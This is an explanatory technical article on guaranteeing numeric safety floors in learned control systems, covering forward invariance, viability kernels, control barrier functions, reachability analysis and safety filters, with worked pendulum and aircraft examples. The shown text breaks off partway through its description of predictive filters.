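# Can a fixed numeric safety floor be guaranteed to hold in a learned system?

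## The question and the terms it needs

A safety floor is a fixed number that a chosen measure of safety must not fall below. The measure might be the distance between a robot and the nearest person, the chance that a drone finishes its flight without a collision, or the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. A learned system is one whose behaviour depends on numbers that training has adjusted rather than on rules that an engineer wrote. Robot controllers, driving software and language models can all be learned systems, and whoever deploys one may want to set a floor and rely on it.

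A developer can guarantee a fixed numeric safety floor in a learned system, but only relative to a stated description of how the system and its surroundings change over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the strictest form of guarantee as a formal proof that a system always meets its specification, relative to a model of how the world behaves. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about robots, for which a guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. If the real world differs from that formal description, a robot may hit someone even though the proof is correct.

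Setting a numeric limit does not guarantee that a system can stay within it. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a 2 kg pendulum, 1 m long, that a motor at its base has to keep upright. The motor can apply at most 3 newton-metres of torque. The pendulum must stay within 0.3 radians of vertical (about 17 degrees) and turn no faster than 0.6 radians per second. If it starts at rest at 0.2 radians, it meets both limits. But gravity pulls it outward with a torque of about 4 newton-metres, which is more than the motor can counter, so a little over half a second later it passes 0.3 radians whatever the controller does.

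### States, actions and two kinds of dynamics

The vocabulary comes from control theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its actions. The *state*, x, is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what happens next. A car's state must include its speed and heading as well as its position, because two cars in the same place at different speeds will move differently. The *action*, u, is what the system does at a given moment. The *policy*, π, is the learned rule that picks an action in each state, and the *weights*, θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine the policy.

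Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the passage from one moment to the next as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), with uₖ = π(xₖ).

Here k counts time steps and w is a disturbance, such as wind or an error in the model. This rule, with the policy plugged in, is the *running dynamics*, which describes how the state changes while the system acts.

Training has a rule of its own, the *update dynamics*, by which the weights change:

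θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜdₜ.

The index t counts training updates, d is the direction in which training moves the weights, and η is the step size. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write their training method in this form. The two rules advance at different rates, since a robot may take thousands of actions between updates. The direction d depends on more than the current weights. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, treat training as a process in which the policy, the data, the environment and the internal state of the optimiser (the program that computes each step) all change together.

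### The floor as a region

Let h(x) be the measure of safety in state x minus the floor. The system is at or above its floor exactly when h(x) ≥ 0, and the set of states where this holds is the *floor region*. For the pendulum's angle, h(x) = 0.3 − |angle|, which is 0.1 at the doomed starting point. Much of the literature instead states limits as a cost that must not exceed zero or some budget, and changing the sign turns one form into the other.

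What a guarantee needs is *forward invariance*: a region is forward invariant if the dynamics never leave it once they start inside it. In continuous time, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it, a region S is forward invariant when

x(0) in S implies x(t) in S for all t ≥ 0, for as long as the motion is defined.

In discrete time, the condition is that if x₀ is in S, then xₖ is in S for every step k ≥ 0. When the rule is the same at every step, it is enough to show that one step from any point in S ends in S, because the same argument applies to each later step.

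A continuous motion cannot leave the floor region without crossing its edge, where h(x) = 0. Nagumo's condition, a classical test for smooth dynamics, therefore only has to be checked there. Training updates are always discrete steps, which can go from well inside the region to well outside without touching the edge. A discrete step can also land in a separate piece of the region, a problem that *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) addresses for networks trained to mark out safe states.

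The floor region is not automatically forward invariant. It is defined by the requirements of the task, and *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that regions defined this way generally contain states from which no permitted action keeps the system inside. The term *safe set* is best kept for a part of the floor region that is forward invariant, or that the available actions can make so. The largest such part is the viability kernel. Technical papers vary in how they use the term. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, calls the whole region h(x) ≥ 0 the "safe set" and then warns that some states in it are not safe in the dynamical sense.

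### Where a floor can be written

The most familiar place to set a floor is a requirement document, such as a technical specification, a contract or a company's safety policy. The document fixes the measure and the number, which any proof about the floor needs. It does not change the running dynamics or the update dynamics, so signing a specification does not affect how the pendulum falls.

A developer can also put the floor into the training objective, either as a penalty for violations or as a limit weighted by an adjustable multiplier. This changes the update dynamics, because the direction of each step now depends on safety as well as reward. It changes the running dynamics only indirectly, through the weights that training produces, and nothing blocks the policy from taking an action that breaks the floor. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, describes methods of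 this kind as leaving the agent free to explore all actions and states regardless of safety. The survey gives as their advantage that they need no explicit model of the agent or its environment. However, Mestres and colleagues observe that the common algorithms for constrained training generally do not guarantee that the limit holds throughout learning.

The remaining place is a check that acts on the running system, known as a safety filter. The policy proposes an action, and the filter passes it on or replaces it. If κ stands for the filter, the running dynamics become

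xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, κ(xₖ, π(xₖ)), wₖ).

A filter directly changes how the state moves, whatever the weights are. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that one filter can therefore supervise a hand-designed planner, a learned policy or a human operator without altering any of them. The update dynamics also stay the same unless the developer trains on the filtered runs. Unlike a penalty, a filter needs a model of the state dynamics and a safe set to defend, and Derajić limits its guarantee to what the model, the safe set and the assumptions about uncertainty cover.

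*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining the last two, with safety terms to shape training and a strict filter at run time.

### How much a floor promises

Even when people agree on the measure and the number, "the floor holds" can mean that every run stays at or above the floor, or only that the average does. Suppose the safety measure runs from 0 to 1, the floor is 0.9, and each run's score is the lowest value the measure reached during it. If ten runs score 1 and an eleventh scores 0, the average is 10/11, or about 0.91, which is above the floor even though one run failed completely.

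| Promise | Condition | Do the eleven runs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The average stays above the floor | The mean score is at least 0.9 | Yes, at about 0.91 |
| Each run stays above the floor with a stated probability | The probability that h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at every step of a run is at least 1 − δ | Yes for δ = 0.1, no for δ = 0.01, if 10 in 11 is the true rate |
| Every state on every run is above the floor | h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at every step, for every permitted disturbance | No |

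Brunke and colleagues draw similar lines with three levels of safety, which they call soft, probabilistic and hard constraints. The soft level covers penalties and limits on an expected total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) divides constraints more finely, listing seven common ways to write them, from a limit on the expected total cost of a run to a limit that must hold with probability one at every step. The expected-cost version is among the most popular. It has the same form as the reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

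A small decision problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how much a limit on every run differs from a limit on the average. Each time the agent goes left, it gains one unit of reward and takes one unit of damage; going right ends the exposure. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so every run ends with damage of 5. If only the *expected* damage must stay at or below 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. Its average damage and average reward are also 5, but a sixth of its runs end with no damage, about a third end with more than 5, and roughly one in forty reaches 20 or more. This policy meets its constraint exactly, but the constraint does not cap the damage in any single run.

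A probabilistic guarantee is much weaker when its probability applies to each step than when the same probability applies to the whole run. A system that stays above its floor with probability 0.999 at each step, independently, has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. The second row of the table refers to whole runs.

The probability that a run contains any violation is never greater than the expected number of violating steps. If a developer keeps that expected number below 0.01, the probability of a bad run is also below 0.01. The reverse does not follow. If one run in a hundred falls below the floor and stays there for 200 steps, and the other runs have no violations, the probability of a bad run is 0.01 but the expected number of violating steps is 2. Mestres and colleagues therefore treat limits on expected cost and limits on whole-run probability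 as related but not equivalent.

The promise about every state directly matches forward invariance. The safe set must remain invariant under every disturbance the description permits, so the description has to include a limit on their size. Schoellig and colleagues describe the expected-cost formulation as trading strict invariance for guarantees about probabilities or averages over the long run.

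### Why a learned system raises the question twice

A controller with fixed weights has fixed running dynamics, which an engineer can in principle analyse once. Training changes the weights, and because the policy depends on them, each update also changes the running dynamics slightly. A region that was forward invariant before an update may not be afterwards, even if the environment has not changed.

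The same question therefore applies to the weights. Here the measure describes the whole system rather than a single state. An example is the probability that a drone with weights θ completes a flight without a collision. H(θ) is this measure minus the floor, say 0.99. The weight settings with H(θ) ≥ 0 form a floor region in weight space, and the floor holds throughout training if the updates never move the weights out of that region.

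There is little reason to expect ordinary training to do this. An update moves the weights in whatever direction improves the objective, and the region of acceptable weights may have an irregular shape. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) considers a policy that must choose, in each training state, from a convex set of safe actions, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its members. For a nonlinear policy such as a neural network, the set of weights that meets this requirement is generally not convex. Two weight settings can both be acceptable while the setting halfway between them is not, so a developer cannot assume that a path from one acceptable policy to another stays acceptable.

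Training steps can also change a system's behaviour abruptly. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and briefly raised the learning rate, which sets the step size η, in a single spike. All three had been earning comparable rewards before the spike, but training with one of them, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), collapsed and did not recover, while the other two did not collapse. The experiment measured reward, not safety, so it does not show a floor breaking, but it does show that good scores up to one update are weak evidence of good scores after the next.

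Answering one of the two questions does not answer the other. If a filter keeps the system inside a valid safe set whatever action the policy proposes, the floor holds through any change to the policy's weights, as long as training does not alter the filter. The policy itself may still be getting steadily worse. Keeping the weights in their floor region guarantees only what H specifies. If the floor requires 99% of flights to be collision-free, every version of the drone's policy can meet it while crashing on one flight in a hundred.

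## Checking whether the region above the floor can be kept

For a policy with fixed weights, the first check is whether the region above the floor is forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in the region stays there. Simulation alone cannot establish this, because the region contains infinitely many starting states and each run would have to continue forever. Nagumo's test checks, without simulation, whether the direction of motion at any point on the region's edge leads out of it.

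### Nagumo's theorem

Suppose time is continuous and the state obeys ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes and f already includes the policy. Nagumo (1942), a Japanese mathematician who worked on differential equations, found the test. For systems in which the starting state determines the whole future, it takes this form:

A closed region S is forward invariant if and only if, at every boundary point x, f(x) points into S or along the boundary.

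"Closed" means that the region includes its edge, as the region h(x) ≥ 0 does when h is continuous. According to *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020), this condition was the first necessary and sufficient one that did not require solving the equations of motion. Many other mathematicians later found it independently.

The test becomes a calculation when h is smooth. The gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast h changes with each component of the state. Multiplying it by f(x), component by component, and adding up gives the rate at which h changes along the motion. The condition is then

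∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 at every x where h(x) = 0.

A measure that is exactly at its floor must not be falling. Above the floor it may fall as fast as it likes.

Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, work through a system with two state components:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + αx₂, ẋ₂ = −βx₁ − x₂,

where α and β are constants somewhere between 0 and 1. To check that the state stays inside a circle of radius 1, take h(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂². On the circle, ∇h·f = 2 − 2(α − β)x₁x₂. The product x₁x₂ is never larger than ½ in size there, so the whole expression is at least 1. The circle passes the test for every permitted α and β, even though nobody knows their values.

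A region that has to satisfy several floors usually has corners, and a corner has no single gradient. Around 1970, the mathematicians Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis published a version of the test that covers such regions. At each edge point, they consider every direction that points squarely out of the region and require that the motion has no positive component along any of them. Blanchini and Miani's system also passes on a square with corners at (±1, ±1). On the right-hand edge, x₁ changes at the rate −1 + αx₂, which is never positive. At the top right corner, the velocity is (−1 + α, −1 − β), so neither component points outward.

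### Two conditions that are easy to miss

The gradient of h must not be zero at the edge of the region. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, give the example of a state that moves steadily left, ẋ = −1, and a region x ≥ 0. With h = x, the rate of change of h at the edge is −1, so the region correctly fails the test. With h = x³, the region is the same, but the gradient 3x² is zero at the edge. The rate of change of h there is then 0, so the region passes even though the state leaves it. A safety measure with zero gradient at its floor can therefore pass the test whatever the system does.

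The other condition is that each starting state has only one possible future. *Lyapunov-like Descriptions of Strong Forward Invariance for Differential Inclusions* (Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel) gives an example where this condition fails. The region is x ≤ 0, and the velocity is zero inside it and √x outside. The velocity is zero at the edge, so the region passes the test, and a state that starts at 0 can stay there. But x(t) = t²/4 also starts at 0 and satisfies the same equation, and it leaves the region immediately. Nagumo's original theorem did not assume unique solutions and guaranteed only that at least one solution stays in the region.

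Mathematicians usually rule this out by requiring f to be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state, the velocities at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. The square root fails this condition at zero, where its slope is infinite. A neural network built from the usual smooth or piecewise-linear units satisfies it, but a policy that switches abruptly from one action to another does not.

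To account for disturbances, Goebel and colleagues replace the single velocity f(x) with the set of all velocities that the permitted disturbances can produce. If that set is Lipschitz in the state, the region is forward invariant exactly when every velocity in the set passes the same test at every edge point.

Applying the theorem still means checking infinitely many edge points, and Ghorbal and Sogokon note that it gives no effective way to compute the answer. They describe two procedures, based on different characterisations of invariance, that let a computer decide whether the system stays in the region when polynomials define both the region and the dynamics. Where the rate of change of h is zero, the next derivative determines whether h rises or falls, much as acceleration determines which way a stationary car will move. Most neural-network policies are not polynomial, so these procedures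 do not apply to them directly.

### When time moves in steps

Software updates in steps, so its state can jump over the edge of the region. *A Note* (Sacker, 2010) gives an example in which every edge point maps into the region, but the state can still leave. Take the rule xₖ₊₁ = axₖ(1 − xₖ) on the interval from 0 to 1, with a greater than 4. Both end points map to 0, which is in the interval, but the midpoint ½ maps to a/4, which is greater than 1 and therefore outside it.

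The condition that replaces Nagumo's covers every state in the region:

h(f(x, π(x), w)) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) ≥ 0 and every permitted disturbance w.

Testing random states is a weak substitute for proving this. If a = 4.001 in Sacker's rule, the states that jump out form a band around ½ that covers about 1.6 per cent of the interval. A developer who tests 100 states chosen uniformly at random has about a one in five chance of missing the band.

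Sacker also proves that checking the edge is enough under extra conditions. The region must be bounded and have no holes or enclosed gaps, the rule must be continuous, and no two interior states may go to the same next state. The gap condition matters when a region is in several pieces, as in one of Sacker's examples, where the pieces are 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. The rule halves every state in the lower piece and sends x to 2x − 3 in the upper one. All four end points land inside a piece or on its edge, but 2.25 goes to 1.5, which is in the gap. The condition that no two states share a next state is hard to meet, because a good controller often brings many different states to the same target.

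### Bringing in the actions

The tests so far apply to one policy. A developer who has not yet chosen a policy, or who expects training to change it, needs to know whether any policy could keep the system in the region. A region is *control invariant* if every state in it has at least one permitted action that leads to a state in the region. In continuous time, the corresponding test requires that every state x on the region's edge have at least one permitted action u with ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ 0.

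The viability kernel, the largest control invariant part of the floor region, takes its name from viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed for systems with many possible futures. In *Viability Theory*, Aubin (2011) distinguishes the viability kernel, the starting states from which at least one future stays in the region forever, from the *invariance kernel*, the starting states from which every future does. The viability kernel is the relevant one when the system can choose among its futures, and the invariance kernel is relevant when the future depends on something the system can't control, such as wind.

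With both actions and disturbances, the result also depends on what the controller knows when it acts, and the kernel assumes that it reacts to the current state. Blanchini and Miani use the example of a warehouse whose stock rises by the amount produced and falls by the amount demanded each period. Suppose demand varies between 1 and 3 units, production can be anything up to 4, and stock must stay between 0 and 4. A manager who sees the stock each period can always produce enough to bring it up to 4 before demand arrives, which leaves between 1 and 3, so every permitted stock level is in the kernel. A manager who has to fix the whole production plan in advance cannot guarantee that stock stays within the limits for three periods, because total demand over that time can be anything from 3 to 9 units, a spread of 6, and the warehouse holds only 4.

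Control engineers studied these sets long before neural-network policies were common. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999), a survey with 178 references, covers their use in systems with limits on state and action, in robustness analysis and in controller design.

### Computing the kernel by removing states

The usual method starts with the whole floor region and removes the states that cannot be saved. Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets*, write it with a predecessor operation. For any set Ω, Pre(Ω) contains every state from which some permitted action leads into Ω in one step. Starting with Ω₀ as the floor region, each pass computes

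Ωₖ₊₁ = Ωₖ ∩ Pre(Ωₖ).

The first pass removes states that fall below the floor at the next step whatever the system does. Each later pass removes states from which every action leads either below the floor or to a state already removed. After k passes, the remaining states are exactly those from which some course of action keeps the system above the floor for at least k steps. When a pass removes nothing, the remaining set is the kernel. If there are disturbances, the chosen action must lead to a remaining state under all of them.

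For example, an aircraft must stay at or above an altitude of 100 m and can accelerate upward at up to 10 m/s² after allowing for gravity. Its state consists of its altitude z and its descent speed v. The measure is h = z − 100, so the floor region contains every state with an altitude of at least 100 m, whatever the descent speed.

An aircraft descending at 40 m/s when it reaches its 100 m floor will fall below it, whatever the pilot or the policy does. If either pulls up as hard as possible, the altitude after t seconds is 100 − 40t + 5t². The aircraft reaches its lowest point, 20 m, after 4 seconds and gets back to 100 m only after 8. A gentler pull would lose more height.

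For the removal method, assume the system chooses a new acceleration once a second. In one second of full upward acceleration, an aircraft descending at v m/s loses v − 5 metres of altitude and slows its descent by 10 m/s. At 40 m/s, it needs an altitude of at least 135 m to be above the floor one second later, so the first pass raises the limit at that speed from 100 m to 135 m. But an aircraft that starts at 135 m will be at 100 m a second later, descending at 30 m/s. The first pass has already removed that state, so the second pass removes the starting state too. The second, third and fourth passes raise the limit at 40 m/s to 160 m, 175 m and 180 m, and the fifth leaves it unchanged.

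The formula for stopping distance gives the same answer. An aircraft that decelerates at a constant rate a loses v²/(2a) metres of height before it levels off. At 40 m/s this is 1,600/20 = 80 m, so the safe set at that speed begins at 180 m. For a descending aircraft, the kernel is

z ≥ 100 + v²/(2a), with a = 10 m/s².

For an aircraft in level flight or climbing, it is simply z ≥ 100.

Nagumo's test confirms the result. Let b = z − 100 − v²/(2a), which is zero on the curved edge of the kernel. If the aircraft accelerates upward at rate u, b changes at the rate v(u/a − 1). For a descending aircraft this is negative unless u = a, so on the edge only the maximum upward acceleration keeps the state inside the kernel. The same test on the original measure h gives −v at the floor, which does not depend on u. Acceleration changes the speed before it changes the altitude, so a system that waits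 until 100 m to stop a descent cannot keep the aircraft above the floor.

A delay raises the limit further. If the aircraft keeps descending at 40 m/s for half a second before it responds, it loses another 20 m, and the safe set begins at 200 m.

| Descent speed | Lowest safe altitude, immediate response | Lowest safe altitude, half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100 m | 100 m |
| 10 m/s | 105 m | 110 m |
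| 20 m/s | 120 m | 130 m |
| 40 m/s | 180 m | 200 m |
| 80 m/s | 420 m | 460 m |

The right-hand column assumes a constant descent speed during the delay. If an aircraft is descending at 40 m/s and an earlier command is still accelerating it downward at 10 m/s² for that half second, it loses 21.25 m, reaches 45 m/s, and needs another 101.25 m to level off. This raises the limit to 222.5 m. When there is a delay, the state therefore has to include commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect.

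Checking only once a second also hides some violations. Suppose the aircraft is at 100 m and descending at 5 m/s. With full upward acceleration it is back at 100 m one second later, so this state passes the step-by-step check, but halfway through the second it is at 98.75 m. If the floor has to hold at every moment, the developer must add a margin for what happens between checks or use the continuous formula, which requires a starting altitude of at least 101.25 m here.

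### What the kernel does and does not settle

Like the pendulum, an aircraft can be inside its floor region but outside the safe set. At 150 m, it is safe if it is descending at 10 m/s but certain to break the floor if it is descending at 40 m/s. A developer who monitors only altitude gets the same reading in both cases.

From any state in the kernel, some policy can keep the aircraft above the floor, but the policy in use may not. Suppose training produces a policy that never pulls up at more than 5 m/s², although the aircraft could manage 10. When descending at 40 m/s, this policy needs 160 m to level off, so its own safe set begins at 260 m. More training could raise or lower that limit without changing the kernel. A developer can find a particular policy's safe set by running the same removal method with only the action the policy would choose in each state. If the aircraft is weaker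 than its model predicts, however, the kernel itself is wrong.

The kernel can also be empty. A glider in still air always loses height, so it eventually passes 100 m from any altitude, and no state above the floor is safe. The warehouse's kernel is empty if demand is 5 units in every period and production can reach only 4, because stock then falls by at least one unit a period. The first pass removes stock levels below 1, the next removes those below 2, and the fifth removes the last level, a full warehouse. No policy, learned or otherwise, can keep such a floor forever, so more training will not help. The developer has to lower the floor, give the system stronger actions, or promise the floor only for a limited time.

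One way to rule out an empty kernel is to find a state above the floor where the system can stay indefinitely, because that state alone is a control invariant set. For the aircraft, level flight at any altitude above 100 m is such a state. Amine and colleagues assume that such a state exists, which guarantees that the removal method does not remove every state.

### What the computation costs

The aircraft's kernel fits in one formula because two numbers describe its state. For a general nonlinear system, a common approach is to divide the state space into a grid and run the removal method on the grid points. With 100 values per state component, two components need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A fuller description of an aircraft has twelve components: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Its grid would have 10²⁴ points, and storing one byte for each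 would take a trillion terabytes. Each pass also has to try the available actions at every point. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) report in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* that these methods often require so much computation that they can only be run in advance, on systems with few dimensions, or both.

Linear systems are easier, because flat-sided regions called polytopes can replace the grid. Amine and colleagues computed the kernel of a two-component linear system in 0.19 seconds on a laptop. Larger linear systems can still take a lot of computation, since the number of sides can grow with each pass. In *Computing control invariant sets is easy*, Fiacchini and Alamir (2017) identify adding sets together over many steps as a source of complexity in many of these procedures. They replace this operation with conditions that linear programming can check, which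 is a fast standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

Stopping the removal method early is dangerous because every set before the last one is too large. Amine and colleagues state that the method finishes after finitely many passes for linear systems with polytope limits, but there are exceptions, such as xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ, where the action is at most 1 in size and the state must stay within ±10. The first four passes shrink the state limit to 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and 1.5625, and further passes bring it closer to 1 without reaching it. A developer who stopped after four passes would accept a start at 1.5. Even with the best actions, the state would then go to 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17, exceeding the limit of 10.

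An approximation from the inside avoids this problem. If the approximate set is itself control invariant, the guarantee holds on it, and the only loss is that the system stays out of some safe states. *On the Approximation of Invariant Sets for Constrained LDT Systems* (Caravani, 2005) gives an algorithm for linear systems that produces an inner invariant set at every pass, so a developer can stop at any time. For more complicated systems, Massiani and colleagues describe a common compromise in which engineers compute the set for a simpler model with fewer dimensions and then bound how far the full system can stray from it.

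Blanchini and Miani regard the choice between conservative and intractable methods as one of the main concerns of control theory. They recommend computing the exact answer where possible, even if nobody will use it directly, because it shows how conservative a simpler method is. For the aircraft, a fixed rule never to descend below 420 m would be safe at any speed up to 80 m/s. The exact kernel shows that at 10 m/s this rule excludes 315 m of usable altitude.

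### Learning the set from failures

All of these calculations need a model of the dynamics. Amine and colleagues propose finding the kernel without one, by letting the system fail and recording how it fails. Their algorithm keeps a set of permitted state-action pairs, so it learns which actions are safe in each state as well as which states are safe.

The algorithm begins with the stated limits and runs a controller until the state crosses one of the flat sides of the current set. The crossed side is known. In a linear system, how far the next state moves toward that side is a weighted sum of the current state and action, with fixed but unknown weights. With two state components and one action, there are three weights, which three independent samples determine exactly. These weights define a new flat side in the space of states and actions, which excludes the failing state-action pair and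 every other pair that would cross the same side. The algorithm adds this new side to the set, resets the system and repeats.

The test system had a position within ±15, a speed within ±10 and an acceleration within ±5, so it has the same structure as the aircraft. The algorithm recovered the full set from six failing runs, adding eight sides to the original six. This set matched the one the researchers had computed from the true dynamics, and none of 1,200 further runs with random permitted actions left it.

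The proof covers linear systems without noise. It also guarantees that the learned set never excludes a safe pair, so until the algorithm has finished, the set is too large and still permits some failures. Each failure in training is a real crossing of the limit, so the method suits a simulator or a practice limit set well above the real floor. An aircraft could practise with a floor of 2,000 m, provided it handles the same way there as it does near 100 m. The saving over building a model is also small in this test. Any three samples that determine one new side also determine all six numbers in the model, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The removal method would still have to run afterwards, which took 0.26 seconds with the true model.

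Massiani and colleagues studied a simulated hovering craft, a nonlinear system with one state component and one action. They argue that a developer who already has a policy does not need the whole viability kernel, because a constraint has to exclude only the unsafe actions that the policy ranks above the best safe one. Their learner ran for 20 episodes of at most ten steps each, collected 196 samples and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. It underestimated the set of safe state-action pairs by 43 per cent, but the actions it chose differed from the best safe ones by only 2 per cent of the action range on average and 10 per cent at most. The resulting controller was safe when started from nearly all states in the viability kernel, but this does not guarantee safety from every state in it.

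Recovering only the relevant unsafe actions is enough only while the policy stays the same. When the researchers replaced the policy with one that chose actions at random, nearly every unsafe action became relevant, and the learner had to recover almost the whole set. A training update can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The new policy may choose an unsafe action that the old one never came close to choosing and that the learned constraint therefore never had to exclude.

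## Enforcing the floor while the system runs

A constraint learned for one policy can fail when training changes that policy. A safety filter avoids this problem by checking every action the policy proposes and replacing any that would take the system out of a set of safe states. The filter requires this set and, for each state in it, at least one action that keeps the system in the set. Any run that starts in the set then stays in it, whether the policy is a trained network, the same network after more training, or a network with random weights.

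Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note that the filter does not get harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that developers do not have to verify it again when they change that controller. The researchers still want some independent confidence in the main controller, with the filter as an added safeguard.

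An ideal filter would change the policy's actions as little as possible over the whole run. Wabersich and colleagues write this as an optimisation over all future time, which can rarely be solved during a run because it depends on actions the policy has not yet proposed. Practical filters instead minimise the change to the current action. The three main designs differ in how they determine whether an action is safe.

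### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it. It measures how far the state is from the edge of the safe set, which is usually not the same as its distance from the floor. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Far inside the set h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. A quantity that obeys this rule is always at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it stays positive if it starts positive. With α = 0.5 per second and a starting value of 40, h is still at least 14.7 after two seconds and 5.4 after four.

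For many machines the action enters the dynamics linearly, as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is the motion that happens anyway and g describes the effect of the action. The limit on dh/dt is then linear in u as well, and the filter can solve this problem at every step:

minimise ½‖u − π(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x), with u within the actuators' limits.

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. Its solution is the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

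For the aircraft with a 100 m floor and 10 m/s² of upward acceleration, the safe set gives h = z − 100 − v²/20 in a descent, and simply h = z − 100 in level flight or a climb. In a descent h changes at the rate v(u/10 − 1), so the condition becomes

u ≥ 10 − 10αh/v.

At 220 m and a descent speed of 40 m/s, the aircraft needs 80 m to level off, which leaves h = 40. With α = 0.5 the filter demands at least 5 m/s² upward. If the policy proposes 7, the filter leaves it alone. If the policy proposes 0, or tries to steepen the dive, the filter commands 5. The demand grows as the aircraft gets lower:

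| Altitude, descending at 40 m/s | h | Least upward acceleration (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 260 m | 80 | 0 m/s² |
| 240 m | 60 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 220 m | 40 | 5 m/s² |
| 200 m | 20 | 7.5 m/s² |
| 180 m | 0 | 10 m/s² |

A smaller α makes the filter act earlier. At 220 m, the filter would require an acceleration of 9 m/s² with α = 0.1, but with α = 1 it would only prevent the aircraft from speeding up its descent.

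The aircraft can always meet the filter's demand. In a descent with h ≥ 0, the term 10αh/v cannot be negative, so the filter never requires more than 10. In level flight or a climb, h is not falling, and every action meets the condition. This includes level flight at exactly 100 m, where the condition permits a downward push that would take the aircraft below the floor a moment later. A run that starts with h above zero never quite reaches that state, but a real filter should keep a small margin from it. Wabersich and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which every state must have at least one action that does better than the limit. This excludes such cases and helps to prevent sudden jumps in the filter's output.

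The simplest choice, h = altitude − 100, does not work. Its rate of change is −v whatever the action, so the condition reduces to v ≤ α(z − 100) and places no limit on u. Suppose an aircraft at 250 m is descending at 60 m/s. With α = 0.5 the condition holds, since 60 is less than 75, and the filter accepts any action from the policy. But the aircraft needs 180 m to level off and is only 150 m above the floor. If it is still descending at 60 m/s when it reaches 220 m, the condition is about to fail, and below that no action satisfies it.

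One repair is to treat v ≤ α(z − 100) as a second floor and apply the barrier condition to it. The acceleration does affect the margin α(z − 100) − v, and when that margin is zero the filter requires u ≥ αv. At 40 m/s and α = 0.5, this is 20 m/s², twice the aircraft's maximum. Lowering α to 0.25 reduces the required acceleration to 10 m/s², but it raises the lowest permitted altitude at 40 m/s from 180 m to 260 m, and the filter still fails at higher speeds.

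A barrier function has to account for what the actuators can do, and for most systems engineers can't derive one from a stopping-distance formula. They look for one using numerical optimisation, simplified models or learning from data. Wabersich and colleagues say that a well-established method for finding barrier functions when actions are limited is an open research question.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

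Reachability analysis computes the function from the dynamics. It assigns to each state a value V(x), the smallest margin above the floor that the system will have if it acts as well as possible from now on. A state is in the viability kernel exactly when V(x) ≥ 0. For the aircraft at 220 m and 40 m/s, the best action is to pull up as hard as possible. Its lowest altitude is then 140 m, so V = 40 m. The barrier function above is the value function for this aircraft.

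For more complicated systems, V is a solution of a differential equation of the kind named after the mathematicians William Rowan Hamilton and Carl Jacobi:

0 = min{ m(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x)·f(x, u) },

where m(x) is the present margin above the floor. The first term says that the worst future margin cannot be larger than the present one. Where it is smaller, because the worst moment is still to come, the second term says that the best action keeps V constant. In the aircraft's descent m − V is v²/20, the height it still has to lose, and full upward acceleration holds V steady.

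A computer usually solves this equation on a grid of states. For the pendulum in the first section, Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points, and an ordinary laptop took about a minute. The computation grows with each added state component, as it does for the removal method, so the approach suits systems with few components. Once the table of values exists, running the filter takes very little computation.

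The basic reachability filter passes every action while V is above a small threshold. At the threshold, it switches to the action that raises V fastest. With a threshold of zero, it lets the aircraft descend at a steady 40 m/s to 180 m and then commands 10 m/s² at once, whereas the barrier filter with α = 0.5 starts to intervene at 260 m. Intervening later gives the policy more freedom but jolts the passengers. A developer can combine the two filters by computing V first and then using it as the barrier function.

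### Predictive filters

A predictive filter does not compute the whole safe set. It shows that the current state is safe by holding a backup plan that starts there. At each time step it goes through the following procedure:

1. It measures the state and reads the action the policy proposes.
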